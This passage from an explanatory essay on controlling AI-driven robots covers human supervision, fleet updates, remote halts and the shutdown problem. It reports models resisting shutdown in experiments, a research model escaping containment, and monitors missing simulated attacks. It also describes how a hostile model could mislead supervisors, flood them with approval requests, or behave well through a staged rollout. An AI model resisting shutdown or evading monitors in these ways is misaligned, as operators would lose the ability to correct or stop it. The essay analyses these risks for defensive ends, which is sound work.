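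Decision times are easy to check as well. Someone who makes 400 decisions an hour has nine seconds for each. If a proper review means watching a 15-second video, that person can't be reviewing every case properly. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. Speed matters when a car is blocking a road, but staff who fear a bad score for being slow may answer before they are sure.

A supervisor's authority also depends on what the robot does when nobody answers its request for approval. If it goes ahead after ten seconds of silence, an absent supervisor has the same effect as one who approves everything. It is safer for the robot to wait or move to a safe state. Supervisors also need to be able to stop a robot without first justifying the lost production. If nobody has stopped a robot in a year, managers should find out whether staff never had a reason to or were afraid to.

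### Supervision under error, misuse and opposition

Supervision works well against errors that develop slowly or that the robot can detect. A person can often tell that an unfamiliar object is a doll or that a blocked corridor is closed for cleaning. But a robot can't ask for help with an error it hasn't detected. In the Tempe crash, the car's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late to ask for help.

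Remote supervision can make misuse easier, because an intruder who takes over a supervisor's account may be able to direct every robot the supervisor can reach. Companies can reduce this danger by limiting what the account can do. For example, an intruder with an Aurora agent's account could give bad advice but couldn't steer the truck. Tesla requires a hardware-based login and records every remote action. Supervisors can also misuse robots, so it makes sense to require a second person's approval for the most dangerous commands. These measures don't help if a robot's only supervisor is its owner and the owner wants it to do harm.

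An AI model working against its operators could mislead a supervisor as well as an automatic checker, so the supervisor needs a separate camera too. The model could also avoid asking for help, or send so many requests that tired staff approve them without looking. Limiting the number of requests would help with the second problem, provided that a robot over its limit has to stop and wait. Supervisors should also be free to check on the robot whenever they choose, not only when it asks.

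Occasional checks would still miss a lot. A supervisor who checks for one random minute each hour has only about a one-in-ten chance of catching five minutes of misbehaviour. Continuous recording, reviewed by separate software, would catch more. But if the AI behaved well until it could injure someone in half a second, a supervisor would have no time to react. People nearby would have to rely on the robot's automatic limits.

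## Commanding, updating and recalling a whole fleet

A fleet is a group of robots that share software, a manufacturer or a command system. A supervisor might look after ten robots, but the company that maintains their software may look after ten thousand. A fleet's operator can change or stop every robot from one desk, and so can anyone who steals the operator's login.

### Why robots in a fleet fail together

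Worn parts usually fail in one robot at a time. If each of 10,000 robots has a one in a thousand chance of breaking a joint each day, about ten break each day and technicians can keep up. A software fault reaches every robot that installs the software, and any of them may fail when it encounters the situation that triggers the fault.

Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis, nearly its whole US fleet, in June 2026 after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that the US road safety regulator said every recalled car had the fault. A software fault can therefore lead a whole fleet to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver misreading a closed ramp doesn't cause other drivers to misread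 it.

Robots can also share a connection, so losing it can stop many of them at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan, China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes this to a lost link to the company's servers, which triggered a safety routine that stops the car where it is. Several vehicles ran into the stopped taxis, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. By September, Baidu had not published the exact cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the reported cause is right, each car did what its designers intended, but a response that may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street blocked traffic when dozens of cars did it at once.

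Robots that look very different can share a weakness. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that could let attackers take over several Unitree models, including both robot dogs and humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

### Checking who gives a command

The operator first has to make sure that the robots accept commands only from authorized people. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted a token, a digital pass that should have proved he owned that one vacuum. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and let him view their camera feeds, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands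 of robot vacuums*. They apparently accepted the token as genuine without checking which robot it was for. Azdoufal reported the flaw, and DJI issued a fix, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026).

A safer command specifies the robot, the action and an expiry time, and carries a digital signature. The sender makes the signature with a secret key, and the robot checks it with a matching public key, which can't be used to make signatures. If anyone alters the command, the check fails. The expiry time prevents an intruder from recording a genuine "unlock the door" command and sending it again next week.

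The robot also has to check what each sender is allowed to do. A customer might be able to set tasks for her own ten robots, and a support technician might be able to read their fault logs, but neither could raise a speed limit.

### Signing and releasing updates

An update needs even more protection, because it can change how a robot responds to every later command. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in cars, describes the usual arrangement. The manufacturer holds a root key that authorises intermediate keys, which sign the software. The vehicle checks the signature before it accepts an update. If someone steals an intermediate key, they can send the whole fleet malicious software that passes the check, until the manufacturer revokes the key. A stolen root key is worse, because the vehicles may have no trusted way to check a replacement, and technicians might have to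 visit each vehicle.

A signature shows who approved an update, but the update may still be faulty. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend releasing each update in four steps. The new software first runs in the background on real sensor data without moving the robot. Next, in a canary release, it controls a small group of robots. The operator then compares those robots with the rest of the fleet, and finally uses thresholds set in advance to decide whether to extend the update or restore the old version.

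Suppose a company sends an update to 1% of its 10,000 robots, then 10%, then all of them, and the update has a fault that appears a day after installation. If the company waits two days between stages, only 100 robots receive the update. If it waits 18 hours, 1,000 robots have the update by the time the first ones fail. If it waits less than 12 hours, or skips the stages, all 10,000 have it by then.

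This assumes that every robot with the update shows the fault. The table is for a rarer fault, which appears in one robot in a thousand on any given day.

| Robots with the update | Chance of seeing the fault within a day | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 30 days |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 7 hours |

With two-day stages, the company has only an 18% chance of noticing this fault among the first 100 robots. It also matters which robots go first. Yang and colleagues imagine a hospital robot working at night in a crowded corridor with a wet floor and a wheelchair user. A hundred thousand daytime runs through empty corridors would not show whether the robot can cope with those conditions.

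The comparison has to cover response times as well as whether the robots finish their tasks. In another of their hypothetical cases, a camera update leaves the success rate at 96%, but the slowest 1% of responses now take at least 128 milliseconds instead of 72. That delay adds about 15 centimetres to the separation needed between the robot and the walking person in the earlier safety-distance calculation. Yang and colleagues would freeze the release and restore the last tested combination of AI model, camera software and calibration settings.

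When an update closes a security hole, a cautious rollout leaves robots at the end of the queue exposed for longer. Even in Meta's data centres, the standard maintenance system takes about 60 days at best to update the software on network cards in more than 90% of the machines, according to *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026). Meta used an additional system to finish one release in under four weeks. Robots are harder to reach than servers in a company's own buildings. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) lists intermittent connections and mixed hardware among the obstacles, and finds that robot developers have no unified method for updating mixed fleets. For urgent security fixes, it makes sense to shorten the stages and restrict what robots may do until they are patched.

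### Finding, halting and collecting the robots

An operator can't stop a robot it has lost track of. An inventory of the fleet should give each robot an identity, preferably a secret key stored in its hardware, since anyone can copy a serial number. It should also record the robot's software version, its location, the person responsible for it and when it last made contact. If version 4.2 turns out to be faulty, the operator can look up which robots run it and whom to phone.

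A remote halt should go to the safety controller, so that it works even if the AI model is the problem. The halt should put each robot into a safe state, because some of the 10,000 robots will be on stairs or carrying hot soup when the order arrives. Each robot should then confirm that it has stopped.

Suppose 9,600 robots in a fleet of 10,000 confirm an order. The other 400 may have flat batteries, no signal or software that ignores the order, and the operator can't tell which remotely. If a technician can visit five robots a day, ten technicians need eight working days to check all 400, and 200 to collect the whole fleet. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for the safety of AI-driven machines, warn that the need to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes limits how quickly anyone can shut down a fleet. Owners can speed this up by switching off their own robots,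 provided the operator can contact the owners and the switch doesn't depend on the faulty software.

Physical recall is also the fallback when an intruder controls the update system, because the operator can no longer trust a repair sent through it.

### The dilemma of the remote off switch

A permanent connection lets the operator halt a robot within seconds, but it gives an intruder or a rogue employee the same power. A robot with no connection is safe from both, but nobody can halt it remotely if it turns out to be dangerous. Alt and colleagues add that a permanent connection raises serious privacy concerns, which is plausible for a robot with cameras in someone's bedroom.

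One compromise is a separate receiver that can stop the robot but can't pass on movement commands or updates, so an intruder who takes it over can't steer the robot. The intruder can still halt the whole fleet, and Wuhan showed how disruptive that can be.

Another safeguard is a permit that expires. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need valid authorisation to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A robot could similarly need a signed permit that lasts 24 hours. If the operator stops issuing permits, every robot goes to a safe state within a day, including any that have lost their connection. But if the permit server breaks down for longer than a day, the healthy robots stop too. A week-long permit would keep them running through most breakdowns, but a dangerous robot could also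 keep working for up to a week. The robot also needs a clock that neither its owner nor its AI can turn back.

How long a robot may work offline before it needs a new permit should depend on how much harm it can do. A robot vacuum that can barely push a chair could reasonably stay offline for months, while a humanoid strong enough to lift a patient should probably need a new permit every day.

### AI in a data centre and AI on board

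Robots whose AI runs in a data centre are easier to halt, because the operator can stop the AI there without contacting each robot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system for research jobs that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Robots whose AI ran under a similar system would stop receiving new plans within that time.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system stops a job. A monitor sends it the job's identity. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores permissions. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if the control system goes down, much as a cut wire triggers an emergency stop.

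A halt can still fail if one step in the process fails. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of a research model getting around its internet restrictions, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Fleet operators would be wise to rehearse halts regularly on a few robots at a time.

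Thirty-five seconds is fast for a fleet but very slow for someone in a robot's path, because a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 35 metres in that time. Cutting off the model's output may not stop the robot immediately either, because the robot could keep following the last plan it received. It therefore needs its own rule for what to do when no new plans arrive. A draft Chinese safety standard would require self-driving cars to use their own systems to handle a lost connection, 凤凰网 reports.

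When robots depend on the same data centre, a failure there can affect all of them. On 11 December 2024, an internal change disrupted all of OpenAI's services for more than four hours. If a fleet had relied on those services for planning, all its robots would have lost their planner at the same time.

Robots that carry their AI on board can keep working through such a failure, and they don't have to send camera images to anyone. But the operator has to reach each robot to halt it, and a thief who disconnects one can keep running the old model indefinitely. Axios points out that no red button can shut off AI, because powerful systems run on many computers and there is "no single plug to pull". A fleet of 10,000 robots with onboard AI likewise has 10,000 separate machines to shut off, though each one is easy to find.

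Many robots will need to run some of their AI on board and some in a data centre. Alt and colleagues note that some of it must run in fast control loops close to the motors. It would be sensible to keep balance, collision limits and the safe stop on board, and to put the most capable planning models in a data centre where someone can switch them off. Whoever runs the data centre would then have a great deal of power over other people's robots.

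### Who should hold the halt power

The manufacturer is often the first to see that robots in different places have the same fault, and it usually knows best how to stop them safely. But a halt costs it money and damages its reputation, so it may wait too long. It could also go bankrupt, leaving nobody to run the switch.

The owner knows what the robots are doing and who is near them, so a hospital, for example, can judge whether its robots should stop at once or finish moving a patient first. But an owner sees only its own robots, and it may be the one misusing them.

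A state can order a halt that neither the manufacturer nor the owner wants. After the Wuhan failure, China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July 2026, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Regulating through permits is slow, however, and a government with its own shutdown switch could use it against opponents or lose it to coup leaders. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would instead require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

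The three could also hold the power jointly. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of losing its key to someone who would halt the fleet maliciously, and a 10% chance of failing to respond in an emergency. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the failures are independent.

| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of a malicious halt per year | Chance that a necessary halt fails |
|---|---|---|
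| Any one of the three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Requiring all three is clearly a bad idea, because more than a quarter of necessary halts would fail. The choice between one and two depends on whether a wrongful halt or a failed one would do more harm. A wrongful halt of warehouse robots mostly delays parcels, so any one holder should be able to halt them. Requiring two is probably better for robots in traffic or operating theatres, where a sudden halt could injure people. In either case, the owner should be able to stop its own robots without asking anyone. Restarting a fleet should take at least two holders, because leaving it stopped for another hour is usually less risky than restarting it too soon.

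### Fleet controls under error, misuse and opposition

Staged updates are very good at containing errors that appear quickly, but much worse at containing those that appear only during a rare event or in a different season. For example, a summer release could have a fault that nobody notices until icy weather. Keeping part of the fleet on the previous version for longer would leave the operator with working robots if such a fault appeared.

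Signed commands keep out intruders who have no key, but they don't stop an employee entitled to use one. Operators can require two people to sign any update or fleet-wide order, and limit how many robots one account can command in an hour. An owner who wants to misuse a robot can disconnect it from the network. An expiring permit would then stop the robot, unless the owner replaces the hardware that checks the permit.

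A fleet is hardest to control when the robots oppose their operators. Robots that run the same AI model might act together without exchanging messages, because each copy could respond to the same event in the same way. A model that behaved well throughout the canary release would reach all 10,000 robots before it did anything wrong. A halt that bypasses the model would still work, but someone has to notice the problem first. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors reliably caught only eight, Axios reports.

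A hostile AI model with access to the update system could also spread changes to robots that were still behaving well. If a model helps write the fleet's software, people should therefore deny it access to the signing keys and use a different system to test its code.

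## Does control depend on robots not thinking for themselves?

The idea that robots can do only what people program them to do holds well for machines that run fixed programs, but AI models learn most of their behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and many people find it reassuring. If it were true of all robots, people could still lose control of them through error or misuse, but a robot's own AI could never work against its operators.

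### From Lovelace to Samuel

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was right about a machine of that kind, which would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace was writing about originality, but her remark also seems to imply that such a machine would be safe, because it couldn't start a revolt on its own.

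In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. A critic could answer that this shows only that Turing didn't work through his instructions fully, but his remarks on learning are harder to dismiss. He proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child, and he expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

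Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel debated this question in the journal *Science* in 1960. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Vice quotes his 1949 warning that every degree of independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines can produce things people haven't put into them. His evidence was a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. The program rated each possible move by giving numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. It then went back over past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could clearly beat its programmer.

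Wiener worried that machines would act faster than people could understand them, so nobody would know when to switch them off until it was too late. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsellable stock before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener therefore thought people had to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

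Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will (part of his reply appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer has specified.

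Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel thought the program that beat him at checkers used only techniques people already knew, but its memory and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel believed that people would have to understand intelligence better than any machine in order to program it, and would therefore stay on top. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

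Samuel held this view for decades. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, called the fears largely unjustified and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. He also pointed out that Wiener had once traced the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Both men thought the trouble would start with people, and they disagreed mainly about whether people would know what they had put into a machine in time to correct it.

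Learned behaviour is a serious problem for Samuel's argument. He chose which features of a game his program would evaluate and left the computer to adjust their weights. The developers of a robot foundation model choose the training data, the structure of the model and the measure of success, and training then sets billions of weights that nobody can read as rules. People still cause everything in the model, but Samuel's reassurance works only if they also intend it, and they can put a behaviour into a model without knowing it is there. OpenAI presumably didn't intend GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse every hazardous request in text and none on a real robot, as it did in one of the experiments on decision checks.

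Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions has held up better, but it is less reassuring than he supposed. If someone orders a robot to patrol a room, the order implies that the robot should keep running until the patrol is finished. A robot could therefore resist shutdown just to finish its job, without having any will of its own.

### Four abilities

"Thinking for itself" can mean at least four things: working out how to reach a goal that someone has set, pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, predicting what its operators will do, or changing its behaviour because of that prediction. A robot can do some of these without the others.

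| Ability | A machine that can do this without consciousness | Robot foundation models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing means | A satnav that plans a route | Yes, they split a job into steps and retry the ones that fail |
| Forming goals | A program that learned the wrong aim in training | Training can produce unintended aims, but there is little sign of lasting ones |
| Predicting operators | A safety filter that forecasts how close a worker will come | Partly, and better in planning models than in those that only produce movements |
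| Acting on the prediction | The same filter when it slows the robot | Yes for avoiding people, and in some tests for avoiding shutdown |

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be conscious, meaning that it has experiences, but control doesn't depend on the answer. A satnav plans a route to the airport without any experience of wanting to get there, and a robot that blocks a doorway is an obstacle whether or not it feels anything.

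A robot can form an unintended goal from a coincidence in its training data, without having an inner life. For example, suppose a warehouse robot is trained to deliver parcels to a shelf, and every training shelf happens to have a green lamp above it. The robot may learn to head for green lamps. At a site where the emergency exit has a green lamp, it would skilfully carry parcels to the exit, which neither its maker nor its owner intended. This is an ordinary error that an engineer can correct after seeing the parcels pile up. An unintended goal is more dangerous if it produces the right behaviour for months, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

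A robot's ability to predict what its operators will do is the hardest ability to assess. Planning models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including a great deal about what supervisors do when a machine misbehaves. Google DeepMind's planner can also detect someone approaching and halt a humanoid. Neither fact shows that a robot at work keeps track of what its own supervisor is likely to do next. The models that turn a single step into joint movements probably do very little prediction of this kind.

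### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

The standard argument that a machine would resist shutdown does not assume that the machine fears death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a short version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The full argument needs four premises, and people have objected to all of them.

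The argument starts by assuming that the robot has a goal and picks the actions that best achieve it. Current robots fit this description loosely. Many imitate recorded movements or carry out one instruction at a time, and some philosophers doubt that AI systems are goal-maximisers at all. But the argument also applies to short-term goals, such as that of a robot that steadily pursues one task for ten minutes.

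It also assumes that the robot will achieve more of its goal if it stays on. This is true of fetching coffee but not of every goal, because a robot that has finished the dishes gains nothing by running for another hour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will try to prevent its off button from being pressed if it expects better results from staying on, and will try to get the button pressed if it expects better results from being off.

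The robot must then be able to foresee a shutdown and do something about it. Many robots can't do this. A robot arm that loads pallets, for example, has no representation of its off switch. Once someone has pressed a hardware stop, even a very capable AI model can't power the motors. A mobile robot with a planning model has more opportunity because it could act before anyone reaches the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* directs its main criticism at the final assumption, that nothing matters more to the robot than its task. A dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Similarly, a robot could prefer to finish its patrol, but prefer to stop when someone asks. The request also gives the robot information, because people who ask for a shutdown have often noticed a danger that the robot missed.

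Engineers would have to train that respect for requests into the robot, and it would have to hold in situations unlike the training. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) give a mathematical reason to doubt that it would. They assume that training fixes an agent's values only in situations it has encountered, and that all sets of values consistent with the training are equally likely. If one of these sets leads a far-sighted agent to accept shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value of being off with the value of some other state that the agent could keep returning to gives an equally likely set that leads it to refuse. The chance of acceptance is therefore at most one half if there is one such state, and at most one in ten if there are nine.

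*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because the situation is new, and AI models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. This is a strong reply, since a model that couldn't apply anything it had learned to a new kitchen would be useless. But the transfer is incomplete, as the gap between refusals in text and on a robot shows, so a model that accepts shutdown in a chat window may not do so reliably when it controls a robot.

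The paper questions whether AI systems would resist shutdown with a catastrophe at stake, partly because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a machine might have. That is a fair criticism of arguments about the end of the world, but the owner of a humanoid needs to worry about much smaller failures. A robot that delays its shutdown by ten seconds to finish lifting a crate could kill someone under the crate.

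### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simple mathematical game to find out when a robot would have a reason to let people switch it off.

The robot in the game has a plan, which it can carry out at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can also switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

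Suppose the robot plans to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a reliable owner is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

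The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, even when it is fairly confident in its plan, because a reliable person stops only bad plans. But people make mistakes, so the last column of the table is for someone who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Value of deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time |
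|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain of the +10 gets 10 by acting and only 9 by deferring, so it does better by bypassing the person. With these payoffs, that holds whenever the robot's confidence is above a threshold of just under 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In their model too, the robot has less reason to defer when it is more certain or the person is less reliable.

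Sometimes it seems right for a robot to act without deferring to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and consider it irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. By contrast, anyone may press the emergency stop on a factory robot, and the owner accepts some needless stops. That policy is easier to defend for a machine that is safe when it stops than for a car in traffic.

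Designers should avoid overconfident robots, but a robot can also have too much doubt. One that is unsure about everything asks about everything, which makes it less useful, and the loss grows as the number of possible actions rises. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot that is too certain and one that is too inefficient to be useful. The game also leaves out other ways of learning what people want. If the robot could find out by searching the owner's emails, it might have a reason to disable the switch, read the emails and then decide for itself.

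### When the robot is wrong about what people want

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know what its owner wants, but its model of its own uncertainty is accurate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when that model contains a mistake.

In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half. A safe alternative is always worth 1. Nine robots in ten have the right values, but the tenth has a sign error, a slip in the code that makes it count the −50 as +54. This robot calculates that the risky plan is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants and that shutting down is worth 0, so it has no reason to obey an order to shut down.

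Off switches are meant to guard against programming mistakes like this sign error. The error coincides with the harmful case 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The best possible outcome in the game is worth only 2, so people lose on average by using the robot, whatever orders they give.

Carey then makes obedience automatic, so that the robot shuts down on command whatever it calculates. People can now order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it starts the risky plan instead. They gain 1 from each sound robot and lose nothing on the faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Only one small part of the system has to work for this, which is also the reasoning behind a hardware stop. But if the faulty robot can act in a way that gives nobody the chance to order a shutdown, it will, and the losses return.

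### The corrigibility problem

An ideal robot would have no reason to look for such a route. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, their attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as the off button if they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve its makers' ability to correct it as it changes, so it may not build or reprogram another machine that lacks an off button.

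The obvious way to get this behaviour is to reward the robot for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to set. Suppose a robot values its finished work at 10 and an obedient shutdown at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. Its average reward is 7. If distracting people lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its average reward rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it has an incentive to distract them.

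A larger reward creates the opposite problem, giving the robot a reason to get itself shut down. If shutdown is worth 20, the robot's expected reward is 15 if it does nothing and 18.9 if it gives up 1 to raise the chance that the button will be pressed to 90%. Soares and colleagues warn that such a robot might deliberately do harm so that people would shut it down.

If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the robot gains nothing by influencing the button in either direction. But an indifferent robot also has no reason to repair the button. Carey adds that even a tiny benefit can change what the robot does. If the button contains a part that the robot could use elsewhere, the robot has a reason to take the button apart.

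Soares and colleagues also reject adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving people or blocking the button, because the robot would still have a reason to find a form of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They think it is unwise to build a machine that has reasons to resist its makers and then rely on barriers to hold it back. But they had no design that met all their requirements, and robot owners need barriers such as fences in the meantime.

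Later proposals avoid some of these problems but have drawbacks. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends giving an AI system the final goal of being shut down, so that a system that escaped control would turn itself off instead of harming people. Such a system might still manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, a danger the paper treats as less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

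Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. In a small grid world, the agents collected coins nearly as well as possible for however long they ran, and they didn't favour longer runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that longer runs are often worth having. A delivery robot with the same training might recharge only half the time, even if a full battery would let it deliver ten times as many parcels.

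### What the experiments found

Palisade Research instructed a robot dog controlled by an AI model to patrol a room. The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, after seeing a person press a large red shutdown button. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

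Most of the evidence comes from AI models without bodies. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In each trial, a model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction on how to respond.

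When the user instructed the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% of trials for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) suggests that particular training choices cause the behaviour, because it differs between companies' models. If so, developers can probably train most of it away.

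Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. This should particularly concern robot makers, because a robot's safety rules usually go in the system prompt. Some models resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a similar series of maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team offered a simpler explanation than a drive to survive, which was that the model had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. The team counted any response other than immediate compliance with the shutdown as a failure, including harmless ones such as trying to submit answers early.

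| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The replacement warning is the most informative row, because a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most there. Clear instructions also worked in 500 trials each with o3 and o4-mini. In a small independent check published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 trials with Palisade's wording and in none with Google DeepMind's. Gemini's written reasoning often included questions about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which is another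 reason for caution.

Google DeepMind concluded that the maths tests provide evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions, but little evidence of models pursuing their own agenda. A critic who commented on the post disputed this distinction, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning exactly as the coffee argument predicts, and that clear instructions outweigh that reasoning only for now. The critic added that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and that training on longer tasks may make the reasoning stronger. A member of the team replied that avoiding shutdown for one assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay on, which the tests don't show.

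The team's explanation fits the maths results better, since resistance disappeared when the instructions were clear or the conflict was gone. This is more reassuring about motives than about robots, because people routinely give robots vague and conflicting orders. Someone who shouts "stop" at a kitchen robot won't add that the order takes priority over the washing-up. Google DeepMind also didn't test its wording on the robot dog. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be about 0.3%, or 30 refusals each time an operator ordered a fleet of 10,000 robots to stop.

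All these percentages describe models from 2025. Their successors, such as GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, may resist less because they are better trained, or resist more because they are better at long tasks. Each new model therefore needs its own test, preferably in the robot it will control.

### Which abilities weaken control

A robot that forms its own goals is the hardest to control, because people can't correct a goal they don't know about. A robot that only chooses how to reach the goals people give it is much less of a problem. That ability makes it useful, and the main danger is that a capable planner may finish the job in a way its owner would have forbidden.

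A robot's ability to predict people can help them or weaken their control over it, depending on what the robot is trying to achieve. A robot that predicts a worker's next step can get out of the way, and one that predicts its supervisor's objection can ask before it starts. The same ability lets a robot foresee a shutdown or behave well only when someone is watching. An unintended goal is therefore much worse in a robot that can also predict its operators.

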